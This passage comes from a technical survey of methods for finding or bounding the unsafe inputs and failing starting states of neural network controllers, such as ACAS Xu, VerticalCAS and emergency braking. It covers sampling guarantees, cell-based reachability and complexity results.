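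On PREMAP's control tasks, the new version was at least ten times faster than the original. With targets of 90% for inner approximations and 110% for outer ones, it exceeded the ten-minute limit only for the inner approximation of Dubinsrejoin. Both versions used ReLU splitting in this test, but input splitting may suit some of the tasks better, so the speedup over PREMAP with its best setting is probably smaller.

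Like the method of Boetius and colleagues, PREMAP2 can weight inputs by how often they occur. Its polytopes are guaranteed, but its volume estimates come with only statistical confidence intervals.

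## Estimates from sampling, with statistical guarantees

The quickest way to estimate a violation rate is to run the network on random inputs and count the violations. Marzari and colleagues ran ACAS Xu network 2.7 on a million uniformly random inputs in half a second, and 2.65% of them violated property 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true rate within 0.16 percentage points of that figure with 99% confidence.

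Plain sampling estimates the violation rate but does not list the unsafe regions. Three methods from the same group aim to provide more information. CountingProVe combines sampling with exact counting to bound the violation rate, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe list boxes that are probably almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe.

### CountingProVe

Bisection is slow because the program has to settle every part of the input space. CountingProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced alongside exact counting, counts exactly in one small random part and scales the result up:

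1. It samples violations in the current box and cuts the box at their median along one input, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
2. It picks one side at random, with equal chances, and discards the other.
3. It repeats these steps until an exact counter can finish quickly on the remaining box, called the leaf.
4. If the leaf holds a share q of all the inputs under study, and a share r of the leaf is unsafe, the estimate after s cuts is 2^(s−β) · r · q. The small positive number β lowers the estimate slightly.
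5. It runs the whole procedure t times and reports the lowest estimate as a lower bound on the violation rate.

In the example network, the median cut along x1 is at about 0.84. Everything to the right of it is unsafe, and so is about 18.5% of the area to the left. If we ignore β, either side gives an estimate of 31.25%, which is the true rate. If the program cuts at 0.5 instead, the left half gives an estimate of zero and the right half gives 62.5%. The average is still correct, but the lowest estimate from many runs will almost certainly be zero, which is a valid but useless lower bound.

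### Why the lower bound holds

Each random choice keeps a given violation with probability 1/2, wherever the cut is, so the violation reaches the leaf with probability 2^(−s). If V is the true violation rate, the expected value of r · q is therefore 2^(−s) · V, and the expected estimate is 2^(−β) · V.

A nonnegative quantity exceeds a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c, by Markov's inequality. Setting c = V shows that a single run overestimates V with probability at most 2^(−β). The reported bound is too high only if all t runs overestimate, which has probability at most 2^(−βt).

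Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350. With these values, a single run's estimate could be too high up to 98.6% of the time, so nearly all the confidence comes from repetition. The chance that all 350 estimates are too high is at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

For an upper bound, the program applies the same procedure to the safe inputs and subtracts the result from one. The paper gives the whole interval the same error limit of 2^(−7). But either end can be wrong, so the argument supports only a limit of 2^(−6), or about 1.6%. With 383 runs instead of 350, the limit for the whole interval would fall below 1%.

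### How much the intervals reveal

For network 2.7, CountingProVe returned an interval from 2.35% to 5.22% after 240 minutes. About 13,000 plain random samples would give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence. Across 34 ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe's intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each to compute.

Much of this width comes from β. Even if every cut were perfect, the lower bound would be 2^(−β) times the violation rate, and the same factor would apply to the safe rate. The interval would then have a width of 1 − 2^(−β), whatever the network. Tests on a two-input network with a true rate of 55.22% match this closely:

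| β | Runs | Interval | Width | Width due to β alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.5% | 3.4 points | 1.4 points | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 7.8 points | 6.7 points | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 65.0 points | 64.6 points | 32 s |

With β = 0.02, the method therefore can't be expected to show that a violation rate is below about 1.4%. This is a serious limit for ACAS Xu, where most rates are between zero and 3%. On five networks that satisfy another property everywhere, the upper bounds were still between 2.26% and 2.88%. A smaller β would help, but keeping the same confidence would require proportionally more runs.

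The method saved time over bisection on small networks. With two inputs, it took 34 to 45 minutes, while bisection took more than three hours. The method also finished the networks that bisection could not, in about two hours with five inputs and five hours with ten.

Other methods have since overtaken it. Boetius and colleagues list exact rates for three ACAS Xu networks, which ProVe_SLR needed between 4.6 and 12.4 hours to calculate:

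| Network | Exact rate | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | A million random inputs, 0.5 s | Certain bounds by branch and bound, 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.44% | 0.61% to 2.26% |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% | 0% to 1.55% |
| 5.8 | 2.20% | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.26% | 1.55% to 3.10% |

CountingProVe's intervals all contain the exact rate. But after one minute on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the branch-and-bound program had produced narrower intervals for all three networks, and these are certain to contain the exact rate. An engineer who needs only an estimate of the rate would do better with plain sampling.

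### ε-ProVe: judging a box by a sample

ε-ProVe does return locations. It draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. If all of them are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all are violations, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the parts, up to a fixed number of successive splits. Boxes that are still mixed at that point stay undecided.

The guarantee comes from Samuel Wilks's 1942 result on tolerance limits. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, a random input from it is safe with probability below R, and n independent inputs are all safe with probability below R^n. The test therefore rejects such a box with a confidence of at least 1 − R^n. This holds for any network because the argument relies only on the random draws.

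For R = 0.99 and 99% confidence, n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2, so 459 samples are enough, regardless of how many inputs the network has. If all 459 are safe, the program lists the box as safe, although up to 1% of its volume may be unsafe.

The 99% describes the test, not any single box that passes it. If a program tests 1,000 boxes that are each slightly more than 1% unsafe, about ten will pass.

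### From one box to the whole list

A longer list requires more samples per box to keep the same confidence in the whole list. If the program tests m boxes with a separate set of n samples for each, the probability that all the verdicts are correct to within the tolerance is at least (1 − R^n)^m. Marzari and colleagues want 99.9% confidence for the whole list with R = 0.995. For 10,000 boxes, this takes about 3,200 samples per box, and they use 3,500.

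They count only the boxes that the program returns. Counting every box it tests would be safer, since each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. With at most 18 successive splits, there are up to 524,287 tests. Covering them all would take 4,006 samples per box, only about 14% more, because the required number grows with the logarithm of m.

With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each box listed as safe is unsafe. The same limit applies to the whole list because its boxes don't overlap. This guarantee is weak for a network with few violations. Network 4.9 has a violation rate of 0.15%, so listing its entire input space as safe would satisfy the guarantee. The entire space would wrongly be classified as safe in the first test about once in 200 runs.

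The paper also promises that the list covers much of the safe set. Let ε be the shortest side a box can have, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the safe set can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kε, the list covers at least a share

((k − 2)/k)^d

of it, where d is the number of inputs. The 2 allows for the loss of up to one grid cell at each end of a side. With five inputs, this promises 0.4% coverage for k = 3, 33% for k = 10 and 90% for k = 100. It promises nothing if the safe set has a slanted border, as in the example network, since no finite number of boxes fits such a set exactly.

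The coverage theorem also requires the smallest possible box to contain more than a fraction 1 − R of the total volume, which is 0.5% in the experiments. A box halved eighteen times contains less than 0.0004%, so the theorem doesn't apply to those settings. Meeting the condition with boxes that small would take about five million samples per box.

### What ε-ProVe found

On three networks with two inputs, the program listed between 251 and 335 safe boxes in less than half a second, and these covered all but 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of the safe area. On network 2.7, it listed 2,165 safe boxes in 23.6 seconds. These cover 95.69% of the inputs, while the safe rate estimated by plain sampling is 97.35%. Most of the difference is presumably in undecided boxes along the border.

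The number of boxes depends heavily on where the program splits. For network 2.1, it ranged from 1,613 to 31,515 across five splitting rules. The main experiments used a rule meant to separate safe samples from unsafe ones, which gave 2,462 boxes.

Marzari and colleagues also checked one list of 252 supposedly safe boxes with an exact counter. Two of the boxes contained violations, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. They compare these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but R = 0.995 allows 0.5%, so both boxes were well within the guarantee. Still, the method labeled some unsafe inputs as safe, which a sound method would never do.

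Boetius and colleagues compared ε-ProVe's upper bounds on the violation rate with the certain bounds from their own program. For networks 4.3 and 5.8, their program gave a tighter bound after 10 seconds than ε-ProVe did after about a minute. ε-ProVe did better on network 4.9, where its bound was 0.73% after 20 seconds and theirs was 1.55% after a minute. The certain bound was both tighter and faster in 13 of 36 cases. ε-ProVe's figures also leave out the violations that its test allows inside boxes it classes as safe. If those runs used R = 0.995, ε-ProVe's bound for network 4.9 should be about 1.2%.

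### Boxes from a random forest

ε-ProVe often cuts the space into many small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, try to cover a preimage with fewer. Their method, RF-ProVe, borrows from random forests, a machine-learning technique that trains many decision trees on random subsets of the data. A decision tree splits the data by asking one question at a time, such as whether x1 is below 0.6, so each of its end points, or leaves, corresponds to a box.

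1. The program labels 20,000 random inputs according to whether the network gives the output of interest, which could be a forbidden one.
2. It trains many trees on random selections of these inputs. Each tree can ask at most five questions in a row.
3. From each tree, it takes the leaves in which every training input has the desired label. These are the candidate boxes.
4. It accepts a candidate that already contains at least n = ln δ/ln R training inputs. For smaller candidates, it draws n new inputs from the box and accepts the box only if all of them have the desired label.
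5. It removes boxes that lie entirely inside others, and stops once the list reaches a target coverage, estimated from 10,000 further samples.

Each tree produces boxes independently, and the final list combines them, whereas the trees in an ordinary random forest would vote. With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, a box needs 1,379 matching samples. This is intended to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the list's volume is wrong.

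The tests in step 4 do not fully support this claim. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so the confidence for a list of 136 boxes could be much lower. Doubling the number of samples would be enough to extend the 99.9% to 1,024 boxes at once. The boxes can also overlap. If they share correct areas but have errors in different places, the whole list can have a larger share of errors than any single box.

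A more basic problem is that large leaves, those with enough training inputs, are not tested on new ones. Their borders were chosen so that those training inputs would all have the same label, whereas Wilks's result requires the box to be fixed before the samples are drawn. Testing every leaf on new inputs would solve this.

New samples matter in practice. When Marzari and colleagues switched off step 4, the error rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on two of three control tasks.

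RF-ProVe has the same coverage formula as ε-ProVe, and the experiments don't meet its conditions either. For the four-input controller that balances a pole on a cart, the theorem would require more than 1.4 billion training samples, but the experiment used 20,000. The coverage figures below are therefore estimates. Stopping as soon as an estimate passes the target also makes that estimate slightly too optimistic.

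| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
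| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's lists are the shortest, apart from a tie with PREMAP on VerticalCAS. The paper says RF-ProVe also needs less time on every task, but ε-ProVe was faster on the cart and the lander. The result for Dubinsrejoin is the most impressive, because neither of the other methods reached the 90% target. The comparison doesn't include PREMAP2, which is faster than PREMAP and would probably be competitive on the cart and the lander.

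If the output of interest is forbidden, a list with 90% coverage leaves out about a tenth of the unsafe set and includes a few safe inputs. It is neither an inner nor an outer approximation, so it can't prove that any particular input is safe or unsafe.

### Small exceptions

Any sampling test of this kind can miss a small unsafe area inside a large safe box. If the limit in the example network is 0.998, the unsafe set is a thin strip along the right-hand edge, covering 0.1% of the square. A test with 459 samples would miss the strip 63% of the time, and the whole square would be labeled safe. With a limit of 1, only the edge itself is unsafe, and random samples would essentially never find it.

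Counterexamples can be this rare in real networks. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) compares random search with a guided search, which begins from carefully chosen starting points, for finding small input changes that alter a network's answer. On networks that recognize handwritten digits, random search found no counterexample in most cases, while the guided search usually succeeded. On ACAS Xu, the guided search found about 22 times as many counterexamples in 24 hours as random search.

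The same kind of exception remains when an ordinary verifier uses sampling. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Wilks's result to tighten a verifier's bounds on each neuron. The tighter bounds hold, with high confidence, for at least a share R of the region, so a region marked "verified" may still contain unsafe inputs.

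### Inputs that matter more than their volume

The tolerated exceptions could also be states that the system visits often. In the cruise-control study, relative speeds run from −200 to 200. A car that follows another steadily spends most of its time at relative speeds near zero. The band from −1 to 1 makes up 0.5% of the range, so a network that output a wrong action everywhere in that band, and nowhere else, would satisfy a guarantee with R = 0.995. If the fault covered only the band from −0.2 to 0.2, a test with 1,379 uniform samples would miss it about one time in four.

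Engineers can instead draw the samples from the distribution of states they expect in use. Wilks's argument still applies, but R then refers to a share of the probability rather than of the volume. The guarantee depends on that distribution being right, and a retrained controller may lead the system into different states.

### Proposing boxes with samples and proving them

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses sampling to choose where to cut and a verifier with sound bounds to check whether each box is safe. The program samples a box, keeps mainly the samples whose outputs are close to the limit, and trains a tree on them to place the cuts along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. The rest works like the branch-and-bound program of Boetius and colleagues.

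An unlucky sample can then cause badly placed cuts, but not a wrong verdict. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the program took 47 to 386 seconds and left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided.

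## Finding the starting states that lead to failure later

The methods so far list states in which the network's action immediately breaks a rule. An engineer may instead want every starting state from which the system later reaches a forbidden state, such as a collision. We call these starting states failing starts.

Either list can include states that are missing from the other. A violation need not lead to a crash, as in the cruise-control example, and a network can satisfy property 2 for every input and still steer an aircraft into a collision over many steps.

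### Why later failures are harder to list

If the plant is piecewise linear, k steps of the control loop form one piecewise-linear network with k copies of the controller, and the exact methods for single networks still apply. But a controller with only four activation regions allows up to 4^20 (about 10^12) sequences of regions over 20 steps. Most tools therefore enclose the possible states after each step in a simple shape, such as a box, and start the next step from that shape. The shape includes states that the system cannot reach, and the tool carries these into the next step along with the reachable ones.

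*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) analyzes an emergency-braking system that shows how quickly this error can grow. The state consists of the distance to a stopped car, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s. A grid of 100 × 100 cells covers these ranges, so each cell is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds.

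The safest cell has distances from 59.4 to 60 m and speeds up to 0.3 m/s. A car that starts there moves at most 1.5 cm in one step. But if it starts at 59.4 m, it crosses into the next cell, so the program marks that whole cell as reachable, including its near end at 58.8 m. The next step starts from 58.8 m. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the car has moved almost 60 m in the program's calculation, although a real car would have moved at most 1.5 m. With this one-step method, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe.

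Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no program can decide for every controlled system whether it ever reaches a forbidden state. This was already known for sufficiently complex plants, but their result holds even when the plant simply takes the network's output as its new state and the controller is a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs. The three numbers represent the current line of a simple computer program and the values of two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. Deciding whether the system reaches a given state would then decide whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general.

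The proof relies on an unlimited number of steps and on counters that can grow without bound. With a fixed number of steps and a piecewise-linear plant, the question is decidable, though possibly very slow to answer. Cell-based methods avoid the problem by marking only finitely many cells, so they always finish, but they leave some cells undecided.

### Passing failure backwards over cells

Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford developed the cell approach for aircraft collision avoidance. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, applied it to the VerticalCAS networks. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) Their version calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision from each cell:

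1. A verifier determines which advisories the network could give somewhere in a cell. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell, down to a minimum size.
2. Cells that overlap the collision zone get a probability of 1, and all others start at 0.
3. For every other cell, the program considers each possible advisory and each way the two aircraft might accelerate. It finds the cells they could be in one second later and assumes the worst of them.
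4. It repeats step 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

In symbols, the bound for a cell c is

p(c) = max over a of Σ_i p_i · (max over c' of p(c'))

where a ranges over the advisories possible in c, p_i is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and c' ranges over the cells that this combination could lead to.

Both maximums can make the bound too high. If one corner of a cell gets a bad advisory, the program treats the whole cell as getting it. It also treats every state in the cell as moving to the worst cell that any of them could reach. The program reduces these errors by splitting cells further where the choice of next cell or advisory makes a large difference.

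The effect was large in a simplified version where the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The last column gives the highest bound for any cell 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| 690,000 | 218 s | 100% |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
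| 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

The networks are the same in every row, so a bound of 100% may mean only that the cells are too large. The full model, which lets the intruder's vertical speed vary, took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 6.05%.

With this method, an engineer who keeps every cell with a bound above 1% gets a list that includes every start whose true collision probability is above 1%, provided the model of how the aircraft accelerate is right. But the method cannot confirm that any cell on the list is dangerous.

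### Tracing collisions back to their starts

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) start from the collisions and work backwards. They assume that the intruder flies straight, that each aircraft keeps a constant speed, and that the aircraft using the controller follows every advisory immediately. For a given advisory, the motion over one second is then linear, so a program can reverse it exactly.

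The network is harder to reverse, so Bak and Tran change the system slightly. They round the state before the network reads it, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. To find out what the network does in a region, the program now only has to run it once for each rounded state. This works for a network of any size or type. The search has four steps:

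1. The program divides all collision states into pieces. At the first setting there are 1,267,200, including separate pieces for each previous advisory and for level and non-level encounters.
2. It moves a piece back by one second, using the advisory in force at the time.
3. It runs each network that could have been active on every rounded state in the resulting set, and keeps the parts where the network really gives that advisory.
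4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing is left or until some part lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active. Such a part is a failing start.

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually found a starting state that led to failure in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these starting states without rounding, and the original networks also caused collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. The search also found collisions at speeds far from those of any collision found in 150 million random simulations.

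Using a finer rounding, the program found no failing starts for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes. This is a proof only for the system with rounding. It would apply to a real aircraft if engineers built the rounding into the controller, which Bak and Tran suggest could make certification easier. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so the check could miss a collision.

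Bak and Tran did not list all failing starts, because the search from each piece stops at the first one it finds. A program could record that start and continue. The list would then be exact for the rounded system, except that it would miss collisions that happen between checks. The search would probably take much longer where failures are common.

Working backwards also saves time when collisions are rare. An earlier cell-based study of the simpler HorizontalCAS networks, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours and 74 million cells. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's program covered the larger ACAS Xu networks in 61 seconds, using 38,400 pieces and about two processor-hours. But the earlier method can also allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, so the two proofs don't cover the same conditions.

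### Meeting in the middle

Working backwards through a network without rounding is difficult, and the errors grow in that direction too. FABRIC (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*) therefore works forwards through most of the time span and backwards through only the last few steps.

The backward part calculates an outer set, a box that contains every state from which the system might enter the forbidden states. At first, these states could lie anywhere in the operating range, so the program's linear bounds on the physics are loose and the box is large. The program then recalculates the bounds over this box alone, which gives a smaller box, and repeats this until the box hardly shrinks. After five steps back, the boxes for a simple car model were about 40 times smaller than those of the previous best tool.

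The system is safe for the chosen number of steps if the forward sets never touch the forbidden states and the last forward set doesn't touch any of the backward boxes. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC instead needs an inner set, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal. The program builds a candidate box from evenly spread sample points and then checks it with a forward analysis.

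The ranges below cover three network sizes for each system. A single forward analysis checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each property.

| System | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding forbidden states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Car | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

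For the car, only 3 of the 50 steps were backward. The method was slower on the cart, where forward analysis takes only a few seconds. FABRIC tests one given set of starting states and does not map the failing ones. The outer boxes cover every starting state that could fail within a few steps, but a single box usually includes many safe ones too.

### Simulating first, then proving

Cai and colleagues combine simulation with proof to divide the starting states into three groups. Their controller reads camera images, and nobody can describe mathematically which images the real world might produce, so they train a second network to generate an image from the distance to the stopped car and four numbers that represent the surroundings. The results apply to these generated images and not directly to images from a real camera.

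The program runs 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell. If any of them ends in a crash, the cell is unsafe. A verifier then calculates which cells the car could reach from each cell. The program marks the collision cells, then keeps marking every cell that might lead to a marked one until it finds no more. Unmarked cells are safe for any number of steps, because none can lead to a marked cell. Marked cells with no simulated crash remain undecided.

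Cai and colleagues reduce the error from rounding to whole cells by combining two or three steps of the control loop into one large network and rounding only at the end. With the controller acting 20 times per second, this raised the number of safe cells from 0 with one step to 384 with two and 2,669 with three. Combining more than three steps was too slow. In a separate study of an aircraft steering along a taxiway, going from one step to two reduced the final set of reachable cells from 383 to 240 but increased the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955 hours.

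Slowing the controller down also helped, because the car then moves further in each step:

| Decisions per second | Unsafe cells | Safe cells | Undecided cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The slower controllers crashed from slightly more cells, but the program could prove far more cells safe for them. The number of undecided cells therefore reflects how well the analysis works more than how safe the controller is. The three-step analysis took about 374 GPU-hours for the version with ten decisions per second.

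### CLIPPER and the undecided cells

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returned to the 3,868 undecided cells with a new branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER. It calculates linear bounds for the controller and the physics together over many steps. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the set of starting states, the possible states at an intermediate step, or the range of a single neuron. On two other systems, splitting intermediate states as well as starting states shrank the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 for the same number of splits.

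CLIPPER proved 1,116 of the cells safe, about 29%, and left 2,752 undecided. A simple argument about the car settled 1,105 of these safe cells in microseconds each. The controller can brake but not accelerate, and drag slows the car at every step. If the car would roll to a stop before the obstacle without braking, the cell is safe whatever the network does.

The analysis of the network itself settled 44 cells when it rounded to a box after every step and 9 when it carried the bounds through several steps. Only 11 of these were not already among the 1,105. According to the paper, the remaining cells will probably need splits on individual neurons, which CLIPPER can make but never used in these tests. The image-based experiments took 120 GPU-hours. CLIPPER did much better on a standard set of 12 problems with small controllers that read the state directly. It solved 10 of them, and the next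 best tool solved 8.

### Reading a map with many undecided cells

After CLIPPER, the map has 3,463 unsafe cells, 3,785 safe ones and 2,752 undecided ones. Every start in a safe cell is safe, but a cell is labelled unsafe if even one simulation from it crashed, so an unsafe cell may also contain safe starts. The failing starts therefore cover at most 62% of the map. Showing that they cover at least 35% would require a proof that every start in the unsafe cells fails.

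An undecided cell is not equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If 5,000 random simulations from the cell produce no crash, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 0.1% of random runs from it crash. The simulations could still miss a failure that needs a rare starting point or a rare series of images. Verification is harder because it must allow for the worst possible image at every step.

For the slower controller, which makes ten decisions per second, 5,739 cells are provably safe. If the faster controller is safe wherever the slower one is, which is plausible but not proved, roughly 2,000 of its remaining 2,752 cells are safe too.

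The location of the undecided cells also matters. A narrow band along the edge of the unsafe area is normal, and smaller cells would make it narrower. Undecided cells far from any crash, such as those with a slow car and a long distance, more likely come from errors that build up over many steps. For these cells, longer combinations of steps or an argument from the physics would probably help more than further simulations.

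A fallback controller has to treat undecided cells as unsafe. On this map it would take over in 6,215 of the 10,000 cells, although simulated runs crashed from only 3,463 of them.

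## What a full enumeration costs

A program that lists every unsafe region must also search the rest of the input space to prove that the list is complete. That search can take longer than finding the regions, so even a short list can take a long time to produce. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. For controllers with two or three inputs, the measured times range from under a minute to about five and a half hours.

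### Finding one violation

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in the *Reluplex* paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has any counterexample at all is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution can be an on/off pattern for the ReLUs, because a linear program can check whether that pattern's region contains a violation. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

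The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A small example shows the idea. Suppose a puzzle asks for values of a and b, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), such that at least one is true and at least one is false. A network takes a and b as inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = |2a − 1| + |2b − 1| − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

where each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The first two terms add up to 2 only if both inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The third term subtracts 1 if both are false, and the fourth subtracts 1 if both are true. If outputs of 2 or more are forbidden, the only violations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the puzzle's two solutions.

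Larger puzzles work the same way. Each extra variable adds one input and two ReLUs, and each extra condition adds one ReLU. A program that could quickly decide whether a given network of this kind has a violation could therefore quickly decide whether the corresponding puzzle has a solution. The puzzle problem is NP-complete once a condition can involve three variables.

Ferlez and Shoukry point out in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that this kind of proof needs one network input for every variable in the puzzle. The hard cases it produces have many inputs, while most of the controllers discussed here have two to eight.

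### Counting all violations

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violations is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The puzzle network has exactly as many violations as the puzzle has solutions, so a program that counted violations quickly would also count solutions quickly.

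Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. If every condition in a puzzle involves only two variables, as in the example, a program can find a solution in polynomial time or show that none exists. Counting the solutions of such puzzles is still #P-complete.

Counting regions is no easier. Each corner of the input square has its own on/off pattern in the puzzle network, so the number of counterexample regions also equals the number of solutions.

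### Why a short list can take a long time

A network can have an enormous number of unsafe regions, so it may be fairer to measure running time against the length of the list. Drammis and colleagues call a method output-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the size of its output. Their method for listing all activation regions is output-polynomial, but no method for listing only the counterexample regions can be, unless P = NP.

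Suppose a program could list every unsafe region in time polynomial in the size of the network plus the number of unsafe regions. A safe network has no unsafe regions, so on a safe network the program would finish within a limit that depends only on the network's size. An engineer could run the program on any network and stop it at that limit. If it had finished with an empty list, the network would be safe. If it had found a region or was still running, the network would be unsafe. The engineer could therefore decide whether a network is safe in polynomial time.

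Listing only the violating activation regions can waste more work than listing all of them. When a program lists all regions layer by layer, every partial region it reaches contains at least one region of the final list. But a program looking only for violating regions may search a large partial region for hours and find none.

Once the program has found one violation, it can find the rest of the same connected patch much more easily by moving from each region to its neighbors. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. Their program starts in a region where the output is negative and crosses a face only if the output is also negative somewhere on that face. They prove that it finds every region of the connected patch it started in. It does not look for other patches,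 and ruling those out can take exponential time.

### The worst case and the number of inputs

Mosaic's worst-case time is on the order of 2^(M + N + 2^I) for a property with M inequalities and a network with N ReLUs and I inputs. For the vertical collision-avoidance networks, M is at most 112, N is 270 and I is 3, so the exponent is at most 390, and 2^390 is about 10^117. In practice, Teuber and colleagues needed at most 21,800 queries for any of these networks and found at most 49,428 counterexample regions. The bound proves that the method terminates, but it doesn't help estimate how long a real run will take.

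A better picture comes from holding the number of inputs fixed. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along one hyperplane, and N hyperplanes divide an n-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For large N, this grows roughly as N^n/n!, which is polynomial in the number of ReLUs but exponential in the number of inputs:

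| Inputs | Most regions with 270 ReLUs | Most regions with 540 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36,586 | 146,071 |
| 3 | 3,280,726 | 26,244,451 |
| 4 | 220 million | 3.5 billion |
| 5 | 11.7 billion | 379 billion |

A network with 270 ReLUs has 2^270 on/off patterns, about 10^81, but with three inputs at most 3.3 million of them can occur. Doubling the number of ReLUs multiplies that maximum by eight, while adding a fourth input instead multiplies it by 67.

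Ferlez and Shoukry use this formula to prove that verifying such a network takes polynomial time in the number of ReLUs if everything else stays fixed. Their algorithm visits every region and solves a linear program there for each condition on the output. They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute maximums of minimums of affine functions. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form but may then need exponentially more neurons, so converting a controller does not solve the problem.

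The formula does not apply directly to deeper networks, because their later ReLUs switch along bent surfaces. The vertical networks have six layers of 45 ReLUs. Each layer can cut every existing region into at most 15,226 pieces, so the six layers together can produce at most about 10^25 regions. This limit is far below 2^270 but still too large to be useful. Ferlez and Shoukry note that even when the number of regions does grow exponentially, this only suggests that verification is hard, since a verifier may not have to visit every region.

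### Measured times for collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues analyzed eight of the nine vertical networks for intruders in level flight, all except the one for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Each network was run once, and all runs used the same laptop. The query counts are rounded.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
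| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 1,700 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 1,800 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 12,500 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 13,100 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 18,600 | 4.05 |
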